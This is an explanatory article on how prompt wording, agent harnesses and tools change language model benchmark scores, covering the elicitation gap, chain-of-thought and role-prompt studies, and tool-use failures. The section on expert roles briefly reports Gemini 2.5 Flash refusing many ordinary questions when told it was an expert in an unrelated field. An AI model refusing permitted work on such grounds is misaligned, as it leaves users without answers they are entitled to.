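# How Much Prompting and Tool Use Limit Language Model Performance

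## What a model is given besides its training

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets during training and normally doesn't change afterwards. It also depends on what the model is given when it is used, which includes the wording of the request, any accompanying documents and examples, the software tools it can use, and the program that passes text between the model and those tools. Changing these can move a model's test score by a few points or by tens of points, even when the weights stay the same. Buyers care about this because better instructions usually cost less than a better model. Researchers and governments that test models for dangerous abilities care because a model that fails a test with a poor setup may pass it with a good one.

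### One cycle of an agent

Models work on tokens rather than letters. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and software converts input text to tokens and output tokens back to text. The prompt is all the text (or other input) that the model receives before it answers. A user's question is often a small part of the prompt, which also includes standing instructions from the developer, descriptions of tools and the earlier conversation. The whole prompt must fit in the context window, the limited number of tokens that the model can take into account at once. Output tokens also count toward this limit, as Bolin explained in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), an account of OpenAI's coding software.

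A repair job from Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, shows the rest of the machinery. A user writes that there is a syntax error in a file called primes.py and asks for help. The first prompt contains this message and a description of a text-editing tool. It does not contain the file, so at this point nothing in the prompt shows what the error is. The cycle then runs as follows:

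1. The model outputs a tool call. This is a short piece of structured text that names the tool, a command ("view") and a path ("primes.py").
2. A program outside the model reads the call, opens the file and adds its contents, with line numbers, to the conversation.
3. The program sends the whole conversation back to the model as a new, longer prompt, which now includes the file.

Suppose one line of the file is missing its final colon. The model can then output a second tool call containing the faulty line and its corrected replacement. In Anthropic's tool, the old text must match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation, so a model can find the bug and still fail to fix it because it miscopied four spaces. The model only writes requests, and outside code carries them out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a contract between the application and the model.

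The outside code is called the harness, or in many sources the "scaffold". It builds the model's context, runs the tool calls, handles errors and ends the job. An agent is a model together with a harness, acting over several steps. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also defines an agent as this pair, and it lists six jobs for the harness: turning raw signals such as terminal output into something the model can use, choosing what enters the context, running the loop, executing actions, storing files and progress, and checking the work. Checking the work could matter even for primes.py. One harness might run the file after the edit and return any error message to the model, while a simpler one would stop at the model's first output reporting success.

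In the Codex harness that Bolin describes, the cycle of tool calls repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool. The harness adds each result to the end of the prompt, so the prompt grows with every call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls. When the prompt passes a set threshold, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, which is called compaction.

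### Writing down a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them. Bug repairs can be graded automatically. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real issues from Python projects, counts a repair only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. Because outputs vary between runs, evaluators often run the model several times on each task.

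Let B(M, H) stand for the score of model M under setup H. If a benchmark has n tasks, and the model passes task i with probability pᵢ(M, H), then

B(M, H) = 100 × [p₁(M, H) + … + pₙ(M, H)] / n

and any actual run gives an estimate of that number. The setup H takes in everything that an evaluator can change while leaving the weights alone: the prompt, the tools, the harness, the number of attempts, the token budget and, for models that can write out their reasoning before answering, whether that feature is on. It does not include the software that hands out the tasks and adds up the grades, which Anthropic calls the evaluation harness.

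B may not split into one amount for the model plus another for the setup. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), a DeepSeek model beat a MiniMax model on a set of SWE-bench tasks when both ran in the Codex harness, but the order reversed when both ran in the OpenCode harness. Which model is better at those tasks therefore depends on the harness. Studies such as *MedicalHarness* (2026) quantify this by comparing harness variance (the spread in scores when only the harness changes) with model variance (the spread when only the model changes).

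Published results often leave H out. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the full-text articles on models with a reasoning feature, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on or off. They argue that a capability claim without its setup is really a claim about one test configuration. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) calls on reviewers to ask about the harness as routinely as they ask about other experimental settings.

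### The elicitation gap

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. To measure how much an ordinary user misses, an evaluator first states an ordinary setup, H₀. The elicitation gap is then

gap(M, H₀) = best known B(M, H) − B(M, H₀).

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored around 33% on SWE-bench Verified in a simple harness. The best public harness known to use the same model reached 62.2%, a gap of about 29 points. The strongest harnesses typically gave the model more tools or more computation. Many also built in knowledge of the benchmark, for instance with separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and trying again, so some of the 29 points might not carry over to other kinds of repair work.

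The definition uses the words "best known" because nobody can try every setup. The true best score is at least as high as the best score found so far, so the measured gap is a lower bound on the real one. METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, warned in guidelines for evaluators that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used a single simple harness, so it presents its results as a conservative lower bound.

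This argument holds for true scores, but evaluators only have noisy ones. An evaluator who tries twenty setups on the same tasks and reports the highest score is selecting partly for luck and partly for a setup that happens to suit those tasks. Both increase the measured gap. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators tune the setup on one set of tasks, score it on another, and treat a much lower score on the second set as a possible sign of overfitting.

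In the same guidelines, METR sorts failures by how easily more effort would remove them. It calls a failure spurious if, for example, the harness accidentally cuts off the end of the instructions, or the model submits an unchecked answer with most of its token budget left. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept counts as a real failure, and more elicitation may or may not help. Tradeoffs, where a fix for one kind of task causes trouble on another, fall in between. METR offered these categories as informed guesses and had not tested them experimentally.

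The size of the gap also depends on the choice of H₀, the ordinary setup, so a gap quoted without its H₀ means very little. *ShellBench* (2026) ran eleven models in all five of its harnesses. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2% in the Claude Code harness, 8.2 points below its own average over the five. Its average in the other four must then be a little over 63%, and no model scored above 65.3% in any harness, so with Claude Code as H₀ the gap for this model is between 10 and 12 points. If H₀ is instead the harness that suited the model best, the gap among these five is zero by definition.

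METR counts some additional training as elicitation, but in B(M, H) the weights stay fixed, so additional training produces a new model with its own scores. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as unclear how to tell whether a setup reveals a capability the model already has or enables the model to acquire it. An instruction to check the answer may bring out something the model could already do, while a tool that opens primes.py supplies information that the weights could not have held. The elicitation gap includes both effects, so it measures lost performance and only loosely measures hidden ability.

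### Three questions in the word "limit"

The claim that prompting and tool use limit a model's performance can mean that the elicitation gap is large, that it is large compared with the gain from a better model, or that it will persist in later generations. One of these can be true while another is false, as the invented numbers below illustrate. Model B is the successor to model A, and both have the same ordinary setup.

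| Invented scores | Ordinary setup | Best known setup | Elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Model B | 55 | 62 | 7 |

**How large is the gap?** It is 20 points for A and 7 for B.

Someone who uses model A in the ordinary setup would gain more by improving the setup (20 points) than by switching to model B (15 points). Doing both would add 22 points rather than 35, because the two improvements overlap. Someone who already has the best setup for A would gain only 2 points by switching to B.

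The measured gap falls from 20 points for A to 7 for B. B's smaller room for improvement does not explain the fall, since the better setup removes a third of A's failures and only about a sixth of B's. But both gaps are lower bounds, and B's may be too low because people have had less time to find good setups for a new model. If somebody later got B to 75, its gap would also be 20. The comparison also requires the same ordinary setup, H₀, for both models. If B's ordinary setup came with tools that users of A had to add themselves, the gap could shrink because the product had improved, even if the model depended on its tools just as much.

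Answers to the second question depend heavily on what counts as setup. In an early experiment on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, METR (2024) found that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised its success rate from 5% to 30%, a gain comparable to that from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's most elaborate harness. METR's work on prompts, tools and the selection of actions then added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. For prompts and tools alone, this experiment does not support the finding that Gringras and Salahshoor credit to METR, that differences in elicitation far outweigh differences between model versions. METR also cautioned that its figures were not conclusive. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* makes the comparison using compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to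 bring the same improvement.

On the third question, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found evidence against the intuitive prediction that the gap shrinks because more capable models need less help. Starace registered that prediction before running five models in three harnesses on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, the choice of harness changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, by 28 points excluding runs affected by a software defect, and by 14 points counting those runs as failures. The five models were available at about the same time, so the study compares stronger models with weaker ones but does not show how the gap changes across generations.

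### Two kinds of machine-made prompts

Developers increasingly use software to write prompts, and the phrase "automatically generated prompt data" covers two quite different activities.

In prompt optimisation, a program generates many versions of an instruction, tries them on a set of examples and keeps the one that scores best, which the developer then uses at run time. The model's weights do not change. For the repair job, a developer might find this way that adding "run the file before you finish" raises the success rate.

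The other is producing training data. For example, a program or a model generates thousands of broken files, requests to repair them and records of tool calls that led to a working file, and the developer trains a model on these. Training changes the weights, and the prompts used in it don't have to appear in later inputs. Epoch AI lists the two separately among ways to improve a finished model, using "prompting" for changes to the input and "data" for generating material to fine-tune on. Guo and colleagues similarly distinguish optimising a prompt from training planning, tool use and error recovery into the model's parameters.

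Prompting and training also affect the elicitation gap in opposite ways. A new prompt that beats all earlier setups raises the best known score, so the measured gap grows at first. It narrows only when the prompt becomes part of the ordinary setup. Training can narrow the gap directly by raising the score under the ordinary setup, because a model that has learned to run the file before finishing does not need to be told to. If a developer releases a newly trained model together with a new default prompt, users see one improvement, and separating the two effects requires testing the new model with the old prompt.

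## How prompt wording works, and what it still changes

A model's weights define a calculation that turns a sequence of tokens into a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again. The prompt is the start of that sequence, so changing one word changes the input to every later step, although the answer often stays the same. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers found short additions to prompts that raised scores by tens of points, and much of the later work is on whether such additions still have any effect.

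### How a prompt acts on fixed weights

One simplified account treats the model's output as a weighted average over the tasks that a prompt might be setting. Let x be the prompt, y an output and z a possible task. Then

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x, z) p(z|x)

Here p(z|x) is the weight on task z given the prompt, and p(y|x, z) is the probability of output y if z is the task.

Suppose someone pastes the contents of primes.py, which has a syntax error, into a chat and writes "Can you look at this?" With invented numbers, the model might put a weight of 0.3 on finding errors and 0.7 on explaining the code. If it names the syntax error with probability 0.9 when the task is finding errors and 0.1 when the task is explaining the code, it names the error 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of the time. Writing "Find the syntax error" might raise the weight on finding errors to 0.95, which brings the rate to 86%.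 The user sees the error reported more than twice as often, but the model is no better at finding errors, since the 0.9 is unchanged.

Worked examples also change this weight. A list of English words with their French equivalents, ending in an untranslated English word, leaves little doubt that a French translation should come next. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) derives this behaviour mathematically for models trained on artificial text with hidden topics. The formula is an idealisation, because nobody can extract a list of tasks from a real model. Prompts can also change p(y|x, z), most simply by including a document that contains the answer.

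Asking for written working acts on p(y|x, z) too. A model produces a long output one token at a time, and the probability of the whole output is a product:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(y_L|x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

Each factor comes from one pass through the network, and each pass does a limited amount of computation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) uses a school problem that shows why this matters. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A model that answers at once must get from these numbers to "5 hours" without writing any intermediate results. If it first writes that 8 melt each hour, and then that Jay gains 12 an hour, both results become input to later passes, which only have to compute 60 ÷ 12.

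The extra tokens require more computation. A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations is 2 × N × n, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and n is the number of tokens in the prompt and output combined. McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, found this accurate to within 10%. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B short true-or-false logic problems. With a plain question, the model used 216 tokens on average and got 73.3% right. With a prompt that taught it to reason forward from the given facts, it used 945 tokens, more than four times the computation, and got 98.3% right. Some of that gain might come from the advice about method rather than the added computation.

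### The early results

Few-shot prompting means putting worked examples of the task into the prompt. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI popularized it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Their model GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in the TriviaQA benchmark when the prompt held only the question, and 71.2% when it also included example questions and answers.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) added written reasoning to the examples in the prompt. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems like the one about snowballs. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". This raised an OpenAI model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic benchmark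 MultiArith.

Some changes that didn't affect a prompt's meaning also had large effects. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied details of few-shot prompts, such as separators and spacing, without changing their content. Accuracy for Llama 2 13B differed by up to 76 points between formats.

A format effect can also arise in the grading. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on GSM8K with one worked example in the prompt. Their grading program looked for a number after four hash signs, the style that the dataset uses, and the model scored 3.0%. When they took the same solutions and asked the model to state only its final answer, the score was 86.9%. The model had solved most of the problems but written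 the answers in a form that the program didn't recognise. With 16 examples in the prompt, the score rose to 81.1% under the hash-sign method but fell slightly, to 84.5%, under the other. The extra examples had taught the model where to put the number but had not improved its arithmetic.

### Later tests of the same techniques

The most careful repeat tests of prompt wording come from a group at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. Its main test was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The group asked every question many times with each wording, which separates the effect of the wording from random variation between runs.

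In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 times on each question, beginning some prompts with "Please" and others with "I order you". The choice changed GPT-4o's success rate on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points, but it raised the rate on some questions and lowered it on others, and the differences balanced out over the full set. Someone who finds that "please" helps on one question has therefore learned very little about whether it will help on the next. The swings might have been larger than an ordinary user would see because the tests ran at temperature 0. At that setting the model always produces the most probable token, so a slight shift in the probabilities can turn an answer from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. Instructions about the format of the answer had a more consistent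 effect, and removing them lowered the scores.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested "Think step by step" on eight models, with 25 trials per question (*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, 2025). Among the five models without built-in reasoning, average accuracy rose most for Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5 points) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.7 points). GPT-4o-mini's gain of 4.4 points was not statistically significant. These figures overstate the benefit, because the comparison prompt told the models to answer without any explanation or thinking. With neither instruction, most answers began with some short reasoning.

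Written reasoning also made some models less consistent. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share of questions it answered correctly in all 25 runs fell by 17.2 percentage points. Each added step gives the model another chance to make a mistake on a question it would otherwise get right.

The other three were reasoning models, which developers train to write out a chain of thought without being asked. The instruction raised o3-mini's accuracy by 2.9 points and o4-mini's by 3.1, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3. Answers took 20% to 80% longer.

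#### Expert roles

Developers' own guides often recommend opening a prompt with a role, such as "You are a world-class physics expert". Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Playing Pretend*, using six models, the GPQA questions and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader academic benchmark. No expert role reliably improved any model's score on GPQA, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gains. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved with several roles, including by 8.9 points with an engineering expert, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not.

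Telling o4-mini that it was a layperson, a young child or a toddler lowered its accuracy on GPQA. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

The mixture formula may explain the lopsided result. A doctoral physics question already puts nearly all the weight on "answer this as a physicist would", so naming a physicist changes little. Naming a toddler moves weight to a different task, imitating someone who gets physics wrong. In a summary that Penn Today published, Meincke said that people had expected roles to help when language models first came out, and that "it matters less today". The experiment included no early models, so it can't confirm that roles matter less now than they did then.

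#### Rules that stop helping

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) makes the well-known claim that elaborate prompts have become harmful. Khan wrote a prompt called "Sculpting", which told the model to act as a pure mathematical reasoning engine and to use no outside common sense. On 100 GSM8K problems, gpt-4o solved 88 with no added instruction, 93 when told to think step by step, and 97 with Sculpting. On 1,317 problems, a model labelled gpt-5 scored 96.36% when told to think step by step, and 94.00% both with Sculpting and with no added instruction. Khan calls this reversal the "Prompting Inversion".

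One error shows how such a rule could backfire. In the problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than a one-year-old phone, which in ordinary English means it is two years old. Under Sculpting, gpt-5 took the phrase to mean that Ben's phone was older by twice the other phone's age, making it three years old, and got the problem wrong. The ban on common sense led the model to adopt a reading it would otherwise have ignored.

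Khan's results call for caution. Khan ran each problem once, and the advantage of Sculpting on gpt-4o came from four problems. If the two prompts were equally good, all four would favor the same prompt about one time in eight. In one supposed error, gpt-4o continued the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 with 17, which fits the printed numbers better than the official answer of 18. The gpt-5 label is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it isn't clear which model Khan tested. Even at face value, the results don't support the title, because the simple instruction still removed about 40% of the errors the model made without it.

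#### Examples in newer models

Two papers from August 2026 looked at techniques across models. Pushkin and colleagues compared three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, averaging over 10 runs.

Mathstral, which Mistral trained for mathematics, scored 83.8% when given the bare problem and at most 74.2% when the prompt also included worked examples written by people. Qwen's best few-shot score was 87.6%, against 88.6% for the bare problem. (The paper's text gives the best few-shot score as 83.4%, but its results table lists 87.6%.) Examples helped Llama 3.1 8B, the general-purpose model, raising its score from 67.3% to 80.3%. Adding only "Let's think step by step" raised it to 81.4%, and raised the other two models' scores by 2.3 points each.

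Pushkin and colleagues attribute the losses to distraction, because a model has to imitate the style and layout of the examples while it solves the problem. One of their results supports this. When they replaced the human examples with solutions that Mathstral had written itself, its score returned to as much as 83.6%. The comparison shows that training on written reasoning removes the need for examples of it. Their title refers to what happens as models improve, but all three models date from 2024, and the study doesn't follow one line of models over time.

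In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) compared older models with newer ones. They had six models write Python functions, ran each prompt three times, and tested the functions. After exclusions, 195 tasks remained. The table below shows their counts of correct functions, converted to percentages. The last column is for a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and gives two good explanations and two deliberately scrambled ones.

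| Model | Score with the task alone (%) | Change with "step by step" (points) | Change with two examples (points) | Change with right and wrong explanations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 36.9 | −1.2 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3 | −0.5 | +0.9 | +2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.7 | +3.4 | +3.8 | +2.2 |
| Mistral Large | 40.7 | −1.5 | +4.8 | +5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.9 | −0.5 | +4.3 | +3.4 |
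| GPT-4o | 42.4 | −0.9 | +1.2 | +3.9 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the effect of prompting techniques changes differently across model families as newer models come out, and that newer GPT models gain less from structured prompts. The gain from plain examples did fall, from 4.3 points to 1.2, but the prompt with right and wrong explanations helped GPT-4o at least as much as its predecessor. In all three newer models, simply asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the score slightly, while both prompts with examples raised it. An example includes the function's expected input and output, which a request to reason does not.

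These differences amount to ten functions at most, and Rudyk and colleagues did not test whether they could be due to chance. When they repeated part of an earlier study, GPT-4o scored 6.5 points lower on average than it had in the original on the same 195 tasks. That unexplained drop is larger than any effect in the table. The Mistral pair also compares a small model with one of 123 billion parameters, so the effect of generation can't be separated from the effect of size.

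### Where the step-by-step gains went

McGinness and Baumgartner tested leading models from three dates on the same kind of logic problem, using up to six prompts. Each problem required one to three steps of deduction from deliberately unrealistic statements, with irrelevant ones mixed in. The gap between scores with the best and worst prompts was 22 to 36 points for the December 2023 models, 2 to 25 points for the September 2024 models, and 1 to 9 points for the June 2025 models.

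Some of this narrowing is unavoidable as scores approach 100%, since a model that gets 91% with its worst prompt can gain at most 9 points from a better one. Answer length is a more informative clue, because it shows that newer models produced the working that users of older ones had to ask for. In response to a plain question, GPT-4 in 2023 wrote about 2 tokens, just "True" or "False", while GPT-4o wrote 300 and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 wrote over 1,800. McGinness and Baumgartner suspect that developers achieved this through training or hidden instructions added to the prompt, though they couldn't inspect the closed models.

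GPT-4 had already reached 98.7% with its best prompt in 2023, and no 2024 model in the study beat that with any prompt. The main improvement on these problems from 2023 to 2024 was in the score for a plainly worded question. This narrowed the elicitation gap, because the best score stayed about the same.

None of these studies includes a model released in 2026. The newest models that can be clearly identified, such as o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out in the first half of 2025. Rudyk and colleagues chose older models because the tasks became public in February 2024 and a later model might have trained on the answers. "Think step by step" probably adds little to current reasoning models, but this is an extrapolation from the trend in older ones.

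### What the model can't know without being told

Benchmarks show that wording tricks help less than they used to, but not that prompts matter less. A GPQA question or a GSM8K problem includes everything needed to answer it, so rewording it tests only the phrasing. People who use models for work, however, often leave out something that the answer depends on.

Phrasing is the choice of words for a task that the rest of the prompt already specifies. Developers can train a model to be less sensitive to phrasing, because many wordings of the same request should lead to the same answer. Task information is whatever distinguishes the user's intended task from other tasks whose prompts would begin with the same words. When a prompt leaves this information out, the model has to guess the task, and training can only make its best guess more accurate.

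Suppose 60% of people who ask for a travel itinerary want reminders about visas, 40% find them a nuisance, and all of them type the same sentence. If the model has to answer without asking a question first, the best it can do is always include the reminders, which satisfies 60% of users. A stronger model may estimate the split better, but it still can't tell which group a user belongs to without more information, such as another sentence in the prompt, a stored profile, or a reply to a question from the model.

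If H₀ and the best setup both contain a complete benchmark question, the elicitation gap leaves out the performance that users lose by asking incomplete questions.

In a coding study that Rudyk and colleagues describe and partly repeated, Khojah and colleagues (2025) tested 7,072 prompts that combined five techniques. Including examples clearly made the code correct more often, and so did giving the function's signature, meaning its name and the arguments it must accept. Telling the model to act as a developer or to think step by step had no significant effect. The signature provides information that skill at Python can't supply, such as how many arguments the surrounding program will pass and in what order. But a list of packages the function could use, which is also information, made no significant difference.

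#### Leaving requirements out

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models meet requirements that prompts leave out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20. They then tested the output against all 20, using automatic checks that agreed with human judges about 96% of the time.

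Across GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, leaving out a requirement lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6 percentage points on average and by 93.1 points in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so stating it would have added almost nothing. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather. The reasoning model o3-mini met 44.7% of unstated requirements this reliably, about a fifth more than Llama. The pattern fits the distinction between phrasing and task information, except that some task information is so conventional that training can supply it.

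Another drawback of relying on a model's defaults is that its developer can change them. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for that. Over several such updates, large drops in how often outputs met a requirement were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

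Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. They met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 in the same prompt, the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. A few of the requirements conflicted with each other, but models also did worse on many that didn't. Models met about two thirds of the requirements taken from published prompts without being told, so developers had written many instructions that the models didn't need. A good prompt states what the model would otherwise miss. This differs from model to model, which is one reason to use automatic search. Because the requirements came largely from GPT-4o's suggestions and existing prompts, with human annotators choosing among them, the experiment shows how models treat omissions but not how often real users' omissions matter.

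#### Supplying information late

Laban and colleagues compared the effects of phrasing and information in one experiment. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task and cut each into pieces. In one problem, for example, the first piece asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and later pieces give how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt. Fifteen models received each task in three forms: the original wording, all the pieces together as a list, and the pieces one at a time in a conversation with a simulated user. The list tests phrasing because it gives the same content in different words. The conversation eventually gives the same content too, but the model must start responding before it has all of it.

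On average, the models kept 95.1% of their original score with the list and 61% in the conversation. The next table shows the average results for the three weakest and three strongest of the fifteen models, ranked by their score on the original instructions.

| Models | Score lost with the reworded list | Score lost with pieces over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Three weakest | 10% | 45% |
| Three strongest | 1% | 36% |
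| All fifteen | 5% | 39% |

Sensitivity to phrasing nearly disappears among the strongest models, but the drop in performance during conversation shrinks much less. Laban and colleagues slightly overstate this when they describe strong and weak models as getting equally lost. Reasoning models did no better than others. The performance of o3 fell 36%, and that of DeepSeek R1 fell 39%.

The cause is partly that a model's earlier answers become input for every later step, which is also what makes a chain of thought work. Models tended to offer a full solution after the first message or two, filling in missing details with assumptions. When the real details arrived, they often patched that solution and kept the assumptions. Longer answers contained more assumptions, and the reasoning models' answers were on average 33% longer. Whether a conversation went wrong depended heavily on chance, with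 good and bad runs of the same instruction differing by about 50 points on average.

The simulated user was stricter than most people, giving at most one fact per message. But in a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages still caused the problem. The set-up made the task easier in other ways, because every needed fact did arrive and the conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly. Laban and colleagues therefore think real conversations probably go worse.

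Repeating information helped to some extent. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the original instructions and 59.1% when the user gave them in pieces over a conversation. When the user restated everything in a final message, with the model's earlier attempts still in the context, it scored 76.6%. When the user gave all the pieces at once at the start of a new conversation, it scored 90.9%.

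## What tools add

In the experiments by Laban and colleagues, the simulated user had every fact the model needed but gave them late. In much ordinary work the user doesn't have the facts, which is often why they are asking. Guo and colleagues describe this as the limit of prompt engineering, which improves how a request is expressed but can't supply missing knowledge. Search tools can supply it, and other tools do exact calculations or change things outside the conversation, such as files. The effect of tools on scores ranges from almost nothing on some mathematics tests to the entire score on tasks that consist of operating a computer.

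### Where a tool call can fail

Vercel's *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (2026) tested versions of an agent that had different tools for searching the same data. Vercel, a web-hosting company, ran the test with Braintrust, which sells evaluation software. The agent had to answer questions such as "How many open issues mention 'security'?" from a dataset of GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests that people file about software projects. One version could query a database in SQL, the standard database language. Another could search a folder of files by typing commands into bash, a program for operating a computer through text.

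The cycle from the primes.py example can fail at any step, beginning with the tool descriptions in the prompt. An accurate description can still leave out something the model needs. For example, the bash agent's prompt did not explain how the data files were structured. Adding that explanation and some example commands helped, but bash still did worse than SQL.

Next, the model either answers or calls a tool. Developers train recent models to make this choice. If a model answers this question without calling a tool, it can only make up a number, and the reply may look as confident as one based on a search.

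If the model does call a tool, the request may be faulty. Malformed requests are less dangerous because the harness can reject them and return an error message. But a query that searches only issue titles for "security" is valid, so it runs without an error and returns the wrong count.

A tool can fail even when the model uses it correctly. In Vercel's test, commands that should have taken milliseconds hit a 10-second limit because the bash tool was checking 68,000 files.

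The model receives only the text a tool returns, so an outdated or incorrect result can look just like a good one. Vercel and Braintrust eventually found that a bug in how they had loaded the data was causing off-by-one errors.

Finally, the model has to decide what to do with the result. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured how often four models used what they found when working on difficult web-search questions. When a search returned a document that supported the correct answer, the models used it in their reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. Some of the unused documents may have repeated what the model had already found, so leaving them out may not always have been an oversight.

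### Computation, knowledge and action

Whether a better model could do without a tool depends on which limit the tool removes.

Calculators and code interpreters provide exact computation. A model can also calculate by writing out the steps, and better models make fewer mistakes. But multiplying two 20-digit numbers this way takes 400 single-digit multiplications. If a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it gets all of them right only 67% of the time. A short program can also test a million cases in seconds, while writing them out would overflow a context window of a million tokens. A better model can therefore do without a calculator on most exam questions, but not on large computations.

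Search and retrieval (looking up passages in a fixed collection, such as a company's documents) provide knowledge that is missing from a model's weights. Models need this less as they absorb more facts. BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions meant to require long web searches, yet *LiveBrowseComp* reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of them correctly without tools in at least one of four attempts.

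The same project then wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts published within the previous 90 days. The 11 models tested all scored below 2% without tools and between 28.0% and 43.2% with search. Better training can't supply facts from private records or from after the training data ends. Claude Opus 5, for example, came out on July 24 with knowledge up to May, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so it was about two months out of date at release.

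Tools let a model act on files, browsers and terminals. Without them, a person has to do the typing and clicking, however capable the model is. But a better model can make much better use of the same tools. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55.7% and Opus 5 scored 70.6%.

Nobody reports an OSWorld score without tools, because it would be zero. If the ordinary setup H₀ had no tools, the elicitation gap on such a benchmark would equal the best known score, so it wouldn't show whether the tools or prompts were any good. For action tasks, the useful comparisons are between different sets of tools.

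### Scores with and without tools

Comparing a model with and without tools is most informative on questions it could at least attempt from memory. The 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) cover dozens of subjects and are meant to be hard for specialists and hard to answer with a quick internet search. Anthropic tested its models on HLE without tools and with web search, page fetching and code execution.

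LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a page that collects published scores, lists a similar pair of scores that DeepSeek reported for its V4-Pro-0813 model. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model that Alibaba trained for long web searches, with and without web search on two medical benchmarks. These were MedQA, which consists of questions from the US medical licensing exam, and the harder MedXpertQA.

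| Model | Benchmark | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | HLE | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | HLE | 56.5 | 63.9 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | HLE | 56.3 | 64.7 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | HLE | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | ArxivMath | 90.8 | 91.3 | 0.5 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | MedQA | 89.0 | 91.3 | 2.3 |
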